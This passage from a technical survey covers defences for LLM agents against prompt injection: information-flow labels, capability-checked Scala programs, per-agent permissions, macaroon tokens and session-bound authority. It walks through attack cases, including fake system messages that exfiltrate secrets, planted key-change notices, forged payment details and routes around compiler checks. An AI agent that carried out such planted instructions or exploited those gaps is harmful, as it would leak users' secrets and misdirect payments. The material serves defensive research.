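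A developer can also write an exception into the policy in advance, but it should be narrow. The usual method is to reduce untrusted text to a type with few possible values. *Kaer* (2026), which repairs plans that several agents carry out together, applies this method to error reports. A potentially malicious agent can affect the planner's response only through the condition it reports, and the repaired plan must still satisfy the original policies.

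Santos-Grueiro goes further by tying each exception to one argument of one call. A model may propose a value from untrusted text, but only trusted code can check it and issue a "typed release", which is valid for a single destination. For example, a file path from an error log may fill the field for the file to edit, but it can't be used to choose the tool or mark the change as approved. In the invoice example, a release for the total would fill the amount field, and the payee would need separate authority.

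In Santos-Grueiro's test on 400 coding tasks, no unauthorised action got through, and the agent completed 231 tasks safely. An audit of the experiments' policies, which covered 24 kinds of action, initially found 18 problems, nine of them severe. They included overly broad rules and actions with effects that the policy had missed. Santos-Grueiro fixed the problems, but they suggest that even a specialist makes mistakes when writing such rules.

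A data type must allow very few possible values to keep instructions out. Willison discusses a proposal to let an agent read untrusted documentation only as a formal list of functions, with names of up to 30 characters. He suggests that an attacker might name a function `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance()`, after the Unix command that deletes everything in a directory.

### Labels in products

Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) illustrates FIDES with an agent that sorts bug reports for a software project. A stranger's report includes a fake system message that tells the agent to read a file of secrets and post its contents as a public comment. The agent is allowed to read the file, but the result carries a "private" label, and the harness blocks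 the comment because the commenting tool accepts only public data. The developer can have the harness ask a person instead of blocking the comment.

By default, the framework hides untrusted results from the main model and has a quarantined model process them. Developers can turn this off and rely on the policy checks alone, which is simpler to debug and avoids running a second model. The whole context then becomes untrusted as soon as the main model reads one untrusted item, and stays untrusted for the rest of the run unless the developer removes the item.

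The framework treats a tool without labels as trusted and public, the least restrictive combination. A developer who forgets to label the mail tool would get no protection from hostile emails and no warning. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead, which would be safer but block more legitimate work at first.

Ideally, the service that supplies the data would also supply the label, because it has the most information about the source. Microsoft and GitHub have extended GitHub's MCP server to label files and issues from public projects as public and untrusted, and those from private projects as private and trusted. The second rule is convenient but can be wrong, since an employee can paste a stranger's text into a private project. Microsoft has also released a gateway that adds labels to results from servers that do not supply them, and has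 added experimental support for labels to GitHub's command-line agent.

### What labels do not track

Suppose the user tells the assistant to pay Acme early if the bank's latest letter shows a healthy balance. The quarantined model reads the letter and answers yes, so the assistant pays. Acme never receives any text from the letter, but if it knows about the instruction, the early payment reveals something about the user's finances. Computer scientists call this an implicit flow because the choice of action carries the information, not the data in it.

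Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that if an agent takes a given sequence of steps, the public results of those steps do not depend on secret data. This is weaker than preventing implicit flows, which FIDES does not do, so an observer may still learn something from seeing which steps the agent took.

A stronger property, non-interference, would rule this out too. Costa and colleagues reject it as too restrictive because, in practice, it would stop an agent from calling any tool with publicly visible effects after any tool that might read secrets. The assistant could not pay an invoice after opening the mailbox, which is nearly as impractical as total isolation. They also leave out signals such as the timing of an action or the size of a network message.

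Lampson's easier option, limiting how much information a channel can carry, still applies. If the assistant can make one payment a day to Acme, and the amount comes from Acme's own invoice, the payment can reveal little beyond whether and when it happened. But if the quarantined model can read the whole mailbox while it works out the amount, the payment can also carry a five-digit number from someone else's email. Showing that model only the message it needs is therefore safer.

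## Capability-safe programming languages for agents

FIDES compares labels while an agent runs. If the model writes a short program instead of requesting one tool call at a time, a compiler can check similar rules before the program starts. The check is useful only if the text of a piece of code shows what the code can do, which is not true in most popular languages.

### What a function can reach

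Suppose the model writes a function `total`, which takes the text of Acme's email and returns the amount due. In Python, the parameter list doesn't limit what the function can do. Its body can import a file library and delete the mailbox, or import a network library and send the email to a stranger. In an object-capability language, code can affect the world only through references it received or created. If `total` receives nothing but text, the worst it can do is return a wrong number or never finish.

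Four ordinary features break this rule:

- *Open imports* let any code get access to files or the network by naming a library.
- *Global variables* are available to the whole program. If one holds a connection to the payment service, every function can make payments.
- *Reflection* lets a program look up its own parts by name while it runs, including parts that their author marked private. A function that received a forwarder could use reflection to reach the resource behind it.
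- *Unsafe casts* tell the compiler to treat a value as something it is not. In C, a program can turn any number into a memory address, which amounts to forging a reference.

The language E, which Mark Miller and colleagues designed in the 1990s, leaves these features out, and an imported module starts with no access to files or the network. Joe-E is a subset of Java built on the same idea. Hardened JavaScript freezes the built-in objects that all scripts share, so that one script cannot alter them to spy on another, and runs untrusted code in a compartment whose global variables the host program chooses.

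The parameter list can still mislead when a program passes functions as values, because a function can carry references from the place that created it. A caller who receives `total` as a value cannot tell from its parameters whether it also holds the mail tool. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by making the compiler track the references a function carries. The paper uses Scala 3, a general-purpose language that Odersky designed, so he is also testing his own work.

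### Capabilities in a function's type

A type tells the compiler what kind of value to expect, such as a number or text. With *capture checking*, an experimental feature of Scala 3, a type also lists the capabilities that the value may use. This list is the capture set. Here `f` is a capability for a file:

```scala
val save = (s: String) => f.write(s)   // String ->{f} Unit
val tidy = (s: String) => s.trim       // String -> String
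```

Both functions take text. `save` writes the text to the file and returns nothing, so its type has `f` in braces. `tidy` removes surrounding spaces and uses no capability, so its capture set is empty, which makes it *pure*. The compiler works out these sets itself. Each set is an upper limit, so `f` would appear in the set for `save` even if `save` wrote to the file only on some calls.

A caller can use capture sets to restrict code that somebody else wrote. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (Pham, Bračevac and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that accepts only tasks of type `() ->{net} Unit`, which may use only the network. The compiler rejects a task that reads a secret file and sends it, because the file system is not in the set.

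Capture sets also stop code from keeping a capability too long. In Odersky and colleagues' library, a program asks for access to a folder and receives a capability that works only inside one block of code. If the block tries to return a function that still uses the folder, the capability appears in that function's type and the compiler rejects the program. In their tests, the compiler rejected a model's program that tried to return a list of file references from such a block.

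These protections fail if code can make the compiler lose track of a capability. Scala's *Safe Mode* describes a restricted form of the language for untrusted code. It bans unchecked casts, reflection and the annotations that silence the compiler's checks. Code in safe mode can use a global object or library only if its author compiled it in safe mode too, or marked it `@assumeSafe`. The compiler does not verify that code marked this way is safe. One sample library sends an email only after the user confirms it. The agent's code can call this library but not the ordinary mail program behind it.

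### Processing secret text

Odersky and colleagues put secret data in a wrapper called `Classified`. Code can work on the contents only by giving the wrapper a function, through an operation named `map`, and `map` accepts only pure functions:

```scala
val letter = readClassified("bank-letter.txt")
letter.map(text => text.length)     // accepted
letter.map(text => f.write(text))   // rejected: uses f
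```

The accepted function can read the whole letter but has no capability to send its contents anywhere. Its result comes back in another wrapper, so the model that wrote the program never learns the letter's length, even if the program prints it for the user, and the program cannot choose an action based on the length. In the earlier example, where the assistant pays Acme early if the bank's letter shows a healthy balance, the yes-or-no answer would stay wrapped and could not trigger the payment. This prevents the implicit flow that run-time labels in FIDES allow, but it also stops the assistant from doing what the user asked unless a trusted library offers a special operation for it.

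Many useful tasks need a model to read the secret text. The library's `chat` function passes wrapped text to a second model that the user trusts with it, then wraps the answer. The model that writes the programs does not see the text or the answer.

The compiler's approval leaves several things for the caller to check:

- *Whether "pure" functions really are pure.* The type of `chat` lists no capabilities, although the function sends text to another program. Whoever supplies it must ensure that the second model has no tools and remembers nothing between requests.
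- *Errors.* A function can fail with an error message that contains the secret. Scala does not track such errors, because events as common as division by zero cause them, so the caller has to catch them.
- *Timing.* A function can run longer if a digit of the secret is odd. Odersky and colleagues leave such signals out of their guarantee.
- *Whether the answer is right.* A hostile letter can still mislead the second model, and a wrong summary is as well typed as a correct one.

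### Checked programs instead of tool calls

Odersky and colleagues built these ideas into TACIT, an open-source MCP server that works with existing agents. The agent sends it Scala code, and the compiler checks the code in safe mode. If the check fails, the agent receives the error message and can try again. If it passes, the server runs the code, which can reach files, commands and the network only through TACIT's library. When a program prints a wrapped value, the agent sees `Classified(****)` and the user's own screen shows the contents. The security argument assumes that the compiler, the library, the software that runs the code and the second model are trustworthy, and that the main model may be an attacker.

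For the invoice, the model could write a program that finds Acme's message and has the trusted model extract the total. The payments key can also stay wrapped. According to Glama's *TACIT*, a copy of the project's manual from October 2026, a program can attach a wrapped secret to a request to an approved service without being able to read the secret. Like a placeholder, this hides the key but does not control the payment.

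The payment function's type can provide that control. The banking functions that Odersky and colleagues wrote for one of their tests accept the recipient as ordinary text, so the compiler would approve a payment to any account. A developer could instead define a `Payee` type whose values only the library can create, from the user's approved list. The model's code could not forge a `Payee`, because safe mode forbids the necessary casts. A `Payee` would then be a capability in the strict sense.

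To test secrecy, Odersky and colleagues set up a software project with a folder of keys and confidential documents. They combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 planted instructions, which ranged from notes in code comments to fake error messages demanding credentials. They added 11 requests in which the user asked for the secrets directly or posed as someone entitled to them. Each model did all 131 trials with the secrets wrapped, then again with the secrets as ordinary text. The table counts the trials in which a secret appeared in the agent's output:

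| Model | Secrets wrapped | Ordinary text, planted instructions | Ordinary text, direct requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 131 | 0 of 120 | 2 of 11 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0 of 131 | 3 of 120 | 8 of 11 |

Wrapping did not make the agents less useful. Sonnet completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks with wrapped secrets and 83.3% without, while MiniMax completed 90.0% with and 88.3% without. Sonnet without the wrapper often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection. The zeros show that the wrapper worked against fixed attacks on the model, but they are little evidence of how it would hold up against an attacker who writes code to exploit a flaw in the compiler or the library.

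### Checking code while a program runs

In TACIT, the harness runs the loop, and the model supplies one program at a time. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from an overlapping team, lets the model's code run the loop as well. A programmer writes `agent[Int]("find the total on Acme's invoice")` where the program needs a number. When the program reaches that point, a model writes code to fill the gap, and the compiler checks the code as if a person had typed it there. That code can contain further gaps for models to fill.

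The code that fills the gap can use only what is available at that point in the program, so the programmer sets an agent's permissions by choosing where to put the gap. If no payment function is available there, the code can't pay anyone.

The compiler also accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In one example, a model has to subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new number, but its code returns a sentence instead. The compiler rejects the code before any of it runs, so the balance stays at 100. In Python, the subtraction would have happened before the mistake was detected.

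LACUNA can also have a trusted model that can see the secret text write code inside `map`. Under TACIT alone, the main model has to write the function passed to `map` in advance, without seeing the text. The trusted model's code can adapt to the text but still has to be pure.

Both teams adapted the AgentDojo benchmark and compared their results with figures that the CaMeL team had published for the same two models. The table gives the share of tasks completed in each environment and the number of successful attacks, out of roughly 950 per model and system:

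| Model and environment | CaMeL | TACIT | LACUNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, bank | 52.8% | 56.9% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, office | 53.8% | 50.5% | 56.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 63.6% |
| *Gemini 2.5 Pro, successful attacks* | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| o4-mini, bank | 62.5% | 59.0% | 66.0% |
| o4-mini, office | 81.4% | 52.9% | 55.5% |
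| o4-mini, Slack | 68.6% | 47.6% | 49.5% |
| o4-mini, travel | 74.3% | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| *o4-mini, successful attacks* | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Odersky and colleagues describe TACIT's results as comparable to CaMeL's, but with o4-mini, TACIT completed far fewer of the office and Slack tasks. TACIT's one security failure was harmless. The agent booked hotel A, as the user had asked, but quoted the hotel's reviews, which contained a planted recommendation of hotel B.

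LACUNA's seven failures with Gemini are harder to dismiss. Zhao and colleagues point out that the types limit which functions a hijacked model can use, but not how it uses the ones it is allowed. For example, an agent that needs the mail tool for its job can still use it to send the wrong mail.

### Different permissions for each agent

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, which provides some of the protection of a capability-safe language without requiring a new one. CapScope works with Pi, an existing coding agent, and checks each tool call just before it runs. The model still names files and commands as text, but naming a file doesn't give it the right to use that file. CapScope looks up the names in a table of permissions outside the model's context, so Bouras and colleagues call it a reference monitor and not an object-capability system.

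| | TACIT | LACUNA | CapScope |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model produces | a program | code to fill a gap in a running program | ordinary tool calls |
| When the check happens | before the program runs, with some checks during it | before the new code runs, with some checks during it | before each call |
| Where permissions come from | the library and its settings | the code around the gap | a table for each agent |
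| Can it stop a permitted read from leaking through a permitted write? | yes, for wrapped data | yes, for wrapped data | no |

CapScope divides a repair job among several agents. One runs the tests, one edits the source code, and a coordinator gives them their tasks. Before any of them reads the project, a separate model call receives only the user's request and the project's file names, and it proposes the permissions the job will need. Ordinary code checks the proposal and sets it as the upper limit. Each agent then receives a share of those permissions.

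Suppose a test prints a fake notice that the signing key has changed and that someone must put a new one in `src/auth/keys.py`. The new key belongs to the attacker. A policy that covers the whole job has to allow edits to source files so that the bug can be fixed. Under CapScope, the agent that reads the notice can run tests but cannot edit anything.

Bouras and colleagues tried five small Python repairs, with planted instructions in five kinds of places and three runs of each combination, under four policies. The model was Qwen3.5-Flash:

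| Policy | Attacks carried out | Bugs repaired | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents can do anything | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| A fixed list of prohibitions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy for the job, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list barely helped because the attacks used ordinary actions, such as running a script in the project. Most of CapScope's benefit came from separating the agents, not from the model resisting the planted text, since the model still proposed the attacker's action in 34 of the 75 runs. All three successful attacks came through `AGENTS.md`, a file of project instructions that the harness loads automatically. Planted text can influence how the coordinator describes a subtask, and so which permissions the next agent gets.

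CapScope does not protect secrets. An agent allowed to run a search command can search outside the folders it may read, and a test command runs whatever code the project contains. The experiment was small and used one inexpensive model, but the gap between 33 and 3 is too large to be due to chance.

### Can the compiler bear the trust?

TACIT and LACUNA add the compiler and the library to the trusted computing base. TACIT's reusable library is only about 1,000 lines, so a person could review it. The Scala compiler is far bigger, and the part that matters most, capture checking, is new. Scala's developers warn in their documentation that it is "highly experimental and unstable".

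Pham and colleagues found a mistake in the standard library's type for `Try`, which runs a piece of code and stores any error as a value. The type marked the stored result as pure, but retrieving the result could raise the error again. The mistake concerned errors, not access to files or the network, but TACIT's security depends on such types being correct. Pham and colleagues corrected the type using a system that sorts capabilities into kinds, and they proved the system's rules sound in the proof checker Lean. The proof covers a small model of the language, not the compiler. Odersky and colleagues say that a proof for safe mode itself is still to come.

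TACIT also started out without the compiler's safe mode. According to lampepfl's *TACIT*, the project's manual in March 2026, a separate program searched the agent's code for forbidden patterns. Developers who added a database function had to add patterns that blocked direct use of the database. This approach has the same weakness as the lists of forbidden file names that Hardy rejected, because someone has to think of every route to the protected resource. By October, the server had a setting that turned on the compiler's safe mode as well.

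An attacker who controls the model can look for flaws by having it submit one program after another and read each error message. In a conference talk, *Making the AI agents safe with Scala*, Biały and Warchoł (2026) offered material from security exercises in which people used frontier AI models to look for exploits against TACIT. Odersky and colleagues recommend also running TACIT inside a sandbox, so that one compiler bug does not expose the whole machine. A sandbox cannot replace the compiler's check, because an agent that may read a private file and contact its model's provider can send the file's contents to the provider without breaking any of the sandbox's rules.

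The guarantee protects secrecy better than it prevents tampering. A program can wrap any text and write it to a protected file, so an agent could add an attacker's key to the machine's list of accepted login keys. The October manual recommends a setting that makes protected files read-only.

### Can models write this kind of code?

Scala is much rarer than Python in the text that models learn from, and capture checking is rarer still. Odersky and colleagues compared ordinary tool calls with checked Scala on τ²-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers. They tested three open models on airline and retail tasks, averaging ten runs of each task. Scala did better in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. Models had to rewrite between 0.3% and 7.9% of their programs, usually once. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax M2.5 solved 125 with Scala and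 130 without.

LACUNA did worse than ordinary tool calls on τ²-bench. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0% of 392 tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with tool calls, a 14-point gap that Zhao and colleagues nevertheless describe as "on par". The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 29.1% with LACUNA and 33.2% with tool calls. In one set of telecom tasks, the compiler rejected 89% of the code Gemini wrote, which prevented that code from doing damage but also from making progress on the tasks.

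The two studies differ in their models and settings. Zhao and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning and ran each task once. In their system, the generated code also has to manage the conversation, which TACIT leaves to an ordinary loop. TACIT's results suggest that using Scala lowers performance only slightly, so managing the conversation may explain more of the loss than the language does. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, which should make fewer coding errors.

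CapScope doesn't require a new language, but its refusals take time. The model proposed the attacker's action in 34 runs, and in 27 of them it tried more than once. Two of the seven failed repairs happened because the initial policy omitted permission to edit the source code.

### Wrapping existing tools

A checked program is safe only if it cannot bypass the library. The TACIT manual therefore tells users of Claude Code to turn off the agent's own tools for running commands, handling files and fetching web pages, so every service the agent needs must have a Scala version. Odersky and colleagues wrote a few hundred lines for each customer-service domain, about as many as in the tool descriptions they replaced. This code mostly lists the functions and the data they return, and a model can draft it for a person to review. Deciding which values to wrap, and whether a payment takes a `Payee`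 or plain text, requires more thought than you might expect from so little code.

Wrapping more data as classified makes the agent safer but less useful. VirtusLab, a software company that works with Scala, notes in *safe scala an introduction* that a developer cannot classify everything, because agents are valuable for their ability to read and understand files, emails and web pages.

External commands are the largest weakness. Once a Scala program starts another program, the compiler's guarantee no longer applies, and the only protection left is a list of permitted commands. Odersky and colleagues suggest allowing specific safe commands, such as Scala's build tool, `sbt`. But `sbt` runs code from the project's own build files, so an agent that may edit those files and run `sbt` can run code that safe mode never checked. CapScope has the same problem with test commands.

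## Giving an agent only the authority its task needs

CapScope sets its agents' permissions by having a model read the user's request before anything else. This is manageable for five small Python repairs because the jobs are all similar, but it is harder for a general assistant, which gets a different job with every message.

Least privilege assumes that somebody knows in advance what a program is for. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an Android app. Its developer picks permissions from a fixed set, the user sees them when installing the app, and an analyst can read the code to check whether the app needs them. An agent has no code of its own to analyse, and its purpose may change with each request from the user.

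### Two requests about one issue

Christodorescu and colleagues illustrate this with a browser agent that is logged in to GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The user writes "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". They derive three rules from this request: the agent may open issue 745, may write in the comment box, and may touch nothing else in GitLab or the user's browser session.

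A program that enforces these rules needs more detail. The user asked for one comment, so the permission to write should expire after one is posted. The sentence does not name the project, and several projects can have an issue 745, so the program has to find out which project is meant from another source or ask the user. Opening the issue also exposes the model to whatever strangers have written there.

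The user then writes "summarize issue 745 for me", and the right permissions change:

| Action | Commenting | Summarising |
|---|---|---|
| Open issue 745 | yes | yes |
| Post a comment on it | once | no |
| Open another issue that 745 depends on | no | unclear |
| Anything else in GitLab | no | no |

It is unclear whether the agent should summarise both issues when it finds that issue 745 depends on another. Christodorescu and colleagues consider this useful behaviour, and the user would probably welcome it, but a strict reading of the request forbids it. It is fairly safe if the agent can only show the summary to the user, but much less safe if the agent can still post comments.

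When the user makes a second request, the system could erase the agent's context and work out the permissions afresh. That is secure, but the agent forgets everything it has learned. If the system keeps the context, text from strangers stays too and might influence the new permissions. Keeping the old permissions doesn't work either. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, tested this with Progent, which uses a model to turn the user's request into a list of permitted tools with limits on their arguments. When the list stayed fixed after the first request, agents completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions. When Progent wrote a new list for each request, they completed it in 41.

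### A token that any holder can weaken

Suppose the system has decided that the assistant may make payments of up to 1,500 euros until six o'clock this evening. The system needs a credential with exactly those limits, because the ordinary payments key allows far more. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz et al., 2014) describes a token that any holder can restrict further without contacting the service that issued it, by adding conditions called caveats.

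Macaroons rely on HMAC, a standard function that takes a key and a message and returns a short digest. Anyone with the key can recompute the digest, but nobody without it can feasibly produce the right digest for a new message or work out the key from a digest.

The payment service keeps a secret root key *K* and gives the token a public identifier, *id*. The first signature is HMAC(*K*, *id*). Each added caveat *c* produces a new signature, HMAC(previous signature, *c*), which replaces the old one:

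```
s0 = HMAC(K,  id)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "amount <= 1500 EUR")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "time < 18:00 today")
```

The finished macaroon contains the identifier, the two caveats in plain text, and `s2`. It does not contain *K*, `s0` or `s1`.

When the assistant pays Acme 1,240 euros at three o'clock, it sends the macaroon with the request. The service uses the identifier to find *K*, recomputes the chain and compares the result with `s2`. It then checks that the amount is at most 1,500 euros and that the time is before six o'clock. Both caveats hold, so the payment goes through.

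Suppose a hijacked model deletes the time limit so that it can pay later. The service recomputes the chain from the one remaining caveat and gets `s1`, which does not match the `s2` on the token. The model would need to supply `s1`, and it cannot calculate `s1` from `s2`. Changing 1,500 to 9,000 also fails, because every later signature depends on the altered text. The model can append "amount <= 9000 EUR" and compute a valid signature, since it holds `s2`, but the 1,500 limit still applies because the service requires all the caveats to hold.

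Appending lets an honest holder restrict a token before passing it on. Before giving the token to the model, the harness can add "payee = Acme", with the signature HMAC(`s2`, "payee = Acme"). If the model then emails the token to the stranger, the stranger can only pay Acme. The harness must keep the earlier version from the model, because anyone who has `s2` can use the token without the payee restriction.

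The amount limit in this example applies to each payment, so two payments of 1,240 euros would both pass. To cap the total, the payment service has to keep a running total itself, because a macaroon doesn't record earlier payments.

A caveat can also require proof from a third party, such as confirmation from an approval service that the user has agreed. The holder who adds the caveat chooses a fresh key and includes two encrypted copies of it, one for the approval service and one for the payment service. After the user agrees, the approval service uses the key to sign a short-lived macaroon, and the assistant sends both macaroons to the payment service. The payment service can check the proof without any relationship with the approval service.

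The main drawback is that only the issuing service can check a macaroon, because checking it requires the root key *K*, and anyone who has *K* can create any token they like. Signatures with public and private keys avoid this problem but take longer to compute. On the server that Birgisson and colleagues used, an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds and an RSA signature took 458. To withdraw a macaroon early, the service can delete its root key from the database. Because macaroons are so quick to create, a service can also issue ones that last only seconds.

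### OAuth scopes

The RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2021) describes an OAuth token's scope as a space-delimited list of strings that the service defines, such as one for reading mail and another for making payments. The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* describes scopes as too coarse for a request such as transferring 45 euros to one merchant. It adds a structured field for such details, which works only with services that support it.

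The other difference is who can narrow a token. According to *AIP* (2026), a proposal for giving agents verifiable identities, only the authorization server can narrow an OAuth token, and only when it issues one. Another standard, token exchange, lets an agent trade its token for a weaker one, but every handover then requires a request to the central server. In *CAPMAS*, Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026) compared token exchange with a macaroon system for groups of agents. The macaroon system weakened tokens 30 times faster and used about half as many network calls overall. *AIP* still prefers OAuth where a person connects an application to a single service, because nearly every programming library supports it.

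Neither kind of token determines what its limits should be. Macaroons stop an agent from gaining authority, but Veski and colleagues point out that these tokens cannot determine how much authority a sentence calls for.

### Which source may fill which field

*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and create one GitHub issue in a repository the user names. An attacker has hidden an instruction in one of the PDFs to create the issue in the attacker's repository instead. A list of permitted actions does not prevent this, because creating an issue is permitted. The mistake is taking the repository from a PDF instead of from the user's request.

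Their system, IntentCap, divides the text an agent reads into four sources and lets each one fill only certain fields of a permission. The last column applies this to the invoice:

| Source | What it may supply | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | the goal, chosen objects, destinations and approvals | Acme as payee |
| Workflow instructions, such as a skill | the steps of the job | find the invoice, then pay it |
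| Tool descriptions | the available operations and the credentials they use | the `pay` operation |
| Results while the agent runs | observed values | a total of 1,240 euros |

A model drafts a lease, a short-lived permission for one operation that specifies the arguments, number of uses and expiry time. If a field belongs to the user, the draft must point to the words in the user's request that supplied the value. An ordinary program checks this before anything happens. The program refuses a lease for the attacker's repository because the user's request never mentions it. A draft can cover less than the user authorised but never more, and a subtask receives less than its parent.

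Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks, and IntentCap accepted none that it should have refused. It also allowed all 3,813 harmless actions in a separate set. When they merged IntentCap's four sources into a single "trusted context", the checker wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused (94%), so keeping the sources separate accounts for nearly all of the protection.

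These tests used recorded events. Zheng and colleagues have not yet measured how often attacks succeed against a running agent, or tried attacks on the labelling itself. Matching words also can't verify the payee in a request like "pay whoever fixed the boiler", because the request doesn't name one.

### Authority tied to one session

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) issues a separate signed token for each tool call. The token names the agent and the session, and a gateway checks both before passing the call on, much as CapSeal's broker does with its handles. The paper's sample banking policy allows one transfer within 30 seconds. To get the token, the agent must already have permission to check the balance and must declare a permitted purpose, such as paying a bill. The recipient must also have some support in trusted text, such as the user's request. The model supplies the declared purpose,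 so it proves nothing, but it prevents the agent from using the token for a different purpose.

An agent can pass authority to a helper agent in the same session. The helper's token covers the same action and resource, its budget and lifetime cannot increase, and the number of further handovers allowed must drop by at least one each time. The gateway checks the signatures back to the original token. Agents in other sessions can exchange messages with the helper but cannot use its permissions.

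AgentCap withdraws authority from agents that behave suspiciously. Each agent has a trust score, which starts at 0.8. A refused call or an abnormal result multiplies the score by 0.7, so three in a row lower it to 0.56, 0.392 and 0.274. By default, the agent loses its permission to write after the second and all its permissions after the third. A normal result raises the score by only 1% of its distance from 1.

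With these numbers, one refused call would block all payments under the sample policy, which requires a score of at least 0.8 for a transfer. The agent would then need 79 normal results to recover. A stranger whose email provoked a single forbidden call could prevent Acme from being paid that day. Developers can choose gentler settings.

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 planted attacks:

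| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, unprotected | Successful attacks, AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, unprotected | User tasks completed under attack, AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 73.0% | 65.4% |

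Some of the attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o only changed what the agent wrote, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent. The rest exploited arguments or data fields that the policy's author forgot to protect. These attacks failed against GPT-5.4, so its zeros for attack success are due to the model as well as the policy.

### Authority that ends with the subgoal

A time limit is a crude way to end a permission, because nobody knows how long a subgoal will take. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, ties the end to an event instead. In his example, a coding agent has to pass a timeout setting from one source file to another:

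1. The task's contract, a file written in advance, lets the agent use the first file and its tests. It lists the second file as available on request and puts the packaging notes off limits.
2. The agent asks to read the packaging notes, and the monitor refuses.
3. The agent asks for the second file. The contract has a rule for this, so the monitor gives the agent temporary handles for reading and writing it.
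4. The agent edits the file, and the tests pass.
5. The monitor cancels the handles. If the agent tries one again, the monitor refuses.

The system, Portico, relies on tests that the monitor itself has run. The model's report that the subgoal is complete has no effect, because hostile text could trigger or delay it. The agent still remembers the second file's name but can't use it to access the file. Alice gets the same effect by disabling a forwarder.

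Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed all 10 test runs. After the subgoal ended, the agent could reopen the file in all 10 runs with the permanent version and in none with Portico. In six further cases that involved writing to files, changing version-control data or contacting the network, the permanent version carried out every leftover action and Portico carried out none. The results show that an agent can use leftover authority, but not how often an attacker would find a use for it.

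Withdrawing permissions makes agents somewhat less useful. In one set of coding tasks, agents completed 161 of 185 runs (87%) with Portico and 180 (97%) with a fixed list of permissions. Agents with no way to request more access completed only 21%. On real software projects, agents completed 31 of 42 combinations of task and model with Portico, and all 42 with the version that didn't withdraw permissions. Some contracts withdrew a permission too early and provided no way to restore it.

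Applied to GitLab, Portico's method would cancel the permission to comment as soon as GitLab confirmed the comment. The request for a summary would then start with no leftover permissions.

### When the harness summarises the conversation

When a long task fills the model's context window, the harness has a model summarise the earlier messages and continues from the summary, a step called compaction. Compaction does not change tokens and handles that the harness stores outside the context, but it puts at risk any permissions the system has not yet worked out.

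Systems such as Progent derive permissions from the latest message labelled as the user's. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and in every one the harness inserted the summary as a user message. The summary quotes documents and strangers as well as the user, and the permission system treats all of it as the user's words.

In their clearest test, the user tells the agent the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The notice, written by an attacker, states a different account number as fact but contains no instructions. After the conversation is compacted into a summary, the user asks the agent to pay this month's rent. Permissions derived from the user's own messages never allowed a payment to the attacker's account. Permissions derived from the summary allowed it in 290 of 320 cases (91%), or in 59%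 when a stronger model, GPT-5.5, wrote the permissions. In 80 of these sessions, the researchers let another model act on the permissions, and it paid the attacker in 33.

Better summaries solve only part of the problem. Two recent models flagged planted instructions as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details, but they rarely flagged planted data, because a forged notice looks like a real one. Fei and colleagues prove a limit on any system that sees only text. Let *p*L be the probability that it allows a payment to the account in a genuine notice, and *p*A the probability for a forged one. Then

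*p*L − *p*A ≤ TV(*P*L, *P*A)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of text are, from 0 for indistinguishable to 1 for never alike. If an attacker copies the landlord's style perfectly, the distance is 0, and the system must treat both notices alike.

The remedy is to keep a record of who wrote what. When a user message arrives, the harness computes an HMAC tag over its text, the session and a counter. When the conversation is compacted into a summary, the agent reads the summary, but a trusted program also copies the user's messages word for word and signs the complete list in order. Before deriving new permissions, a gate checks the tags, the order and the number of messages. If any check fails, the agent gets no permissions. The number matters because an attacker might otherwise remove a later message in which the user cancelled a payment.

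In 40 attacked sessions without the gate, 18 sets of permissions named the attacker and 7 attacks succeeded. With the gate, no permissions named the attacker and no attacks succeeded when the agent read the summary, but one attack in 40 succeeded when the agent worked only from the user's messages. The gate cannot help when the user doesn't specify whom to pay.

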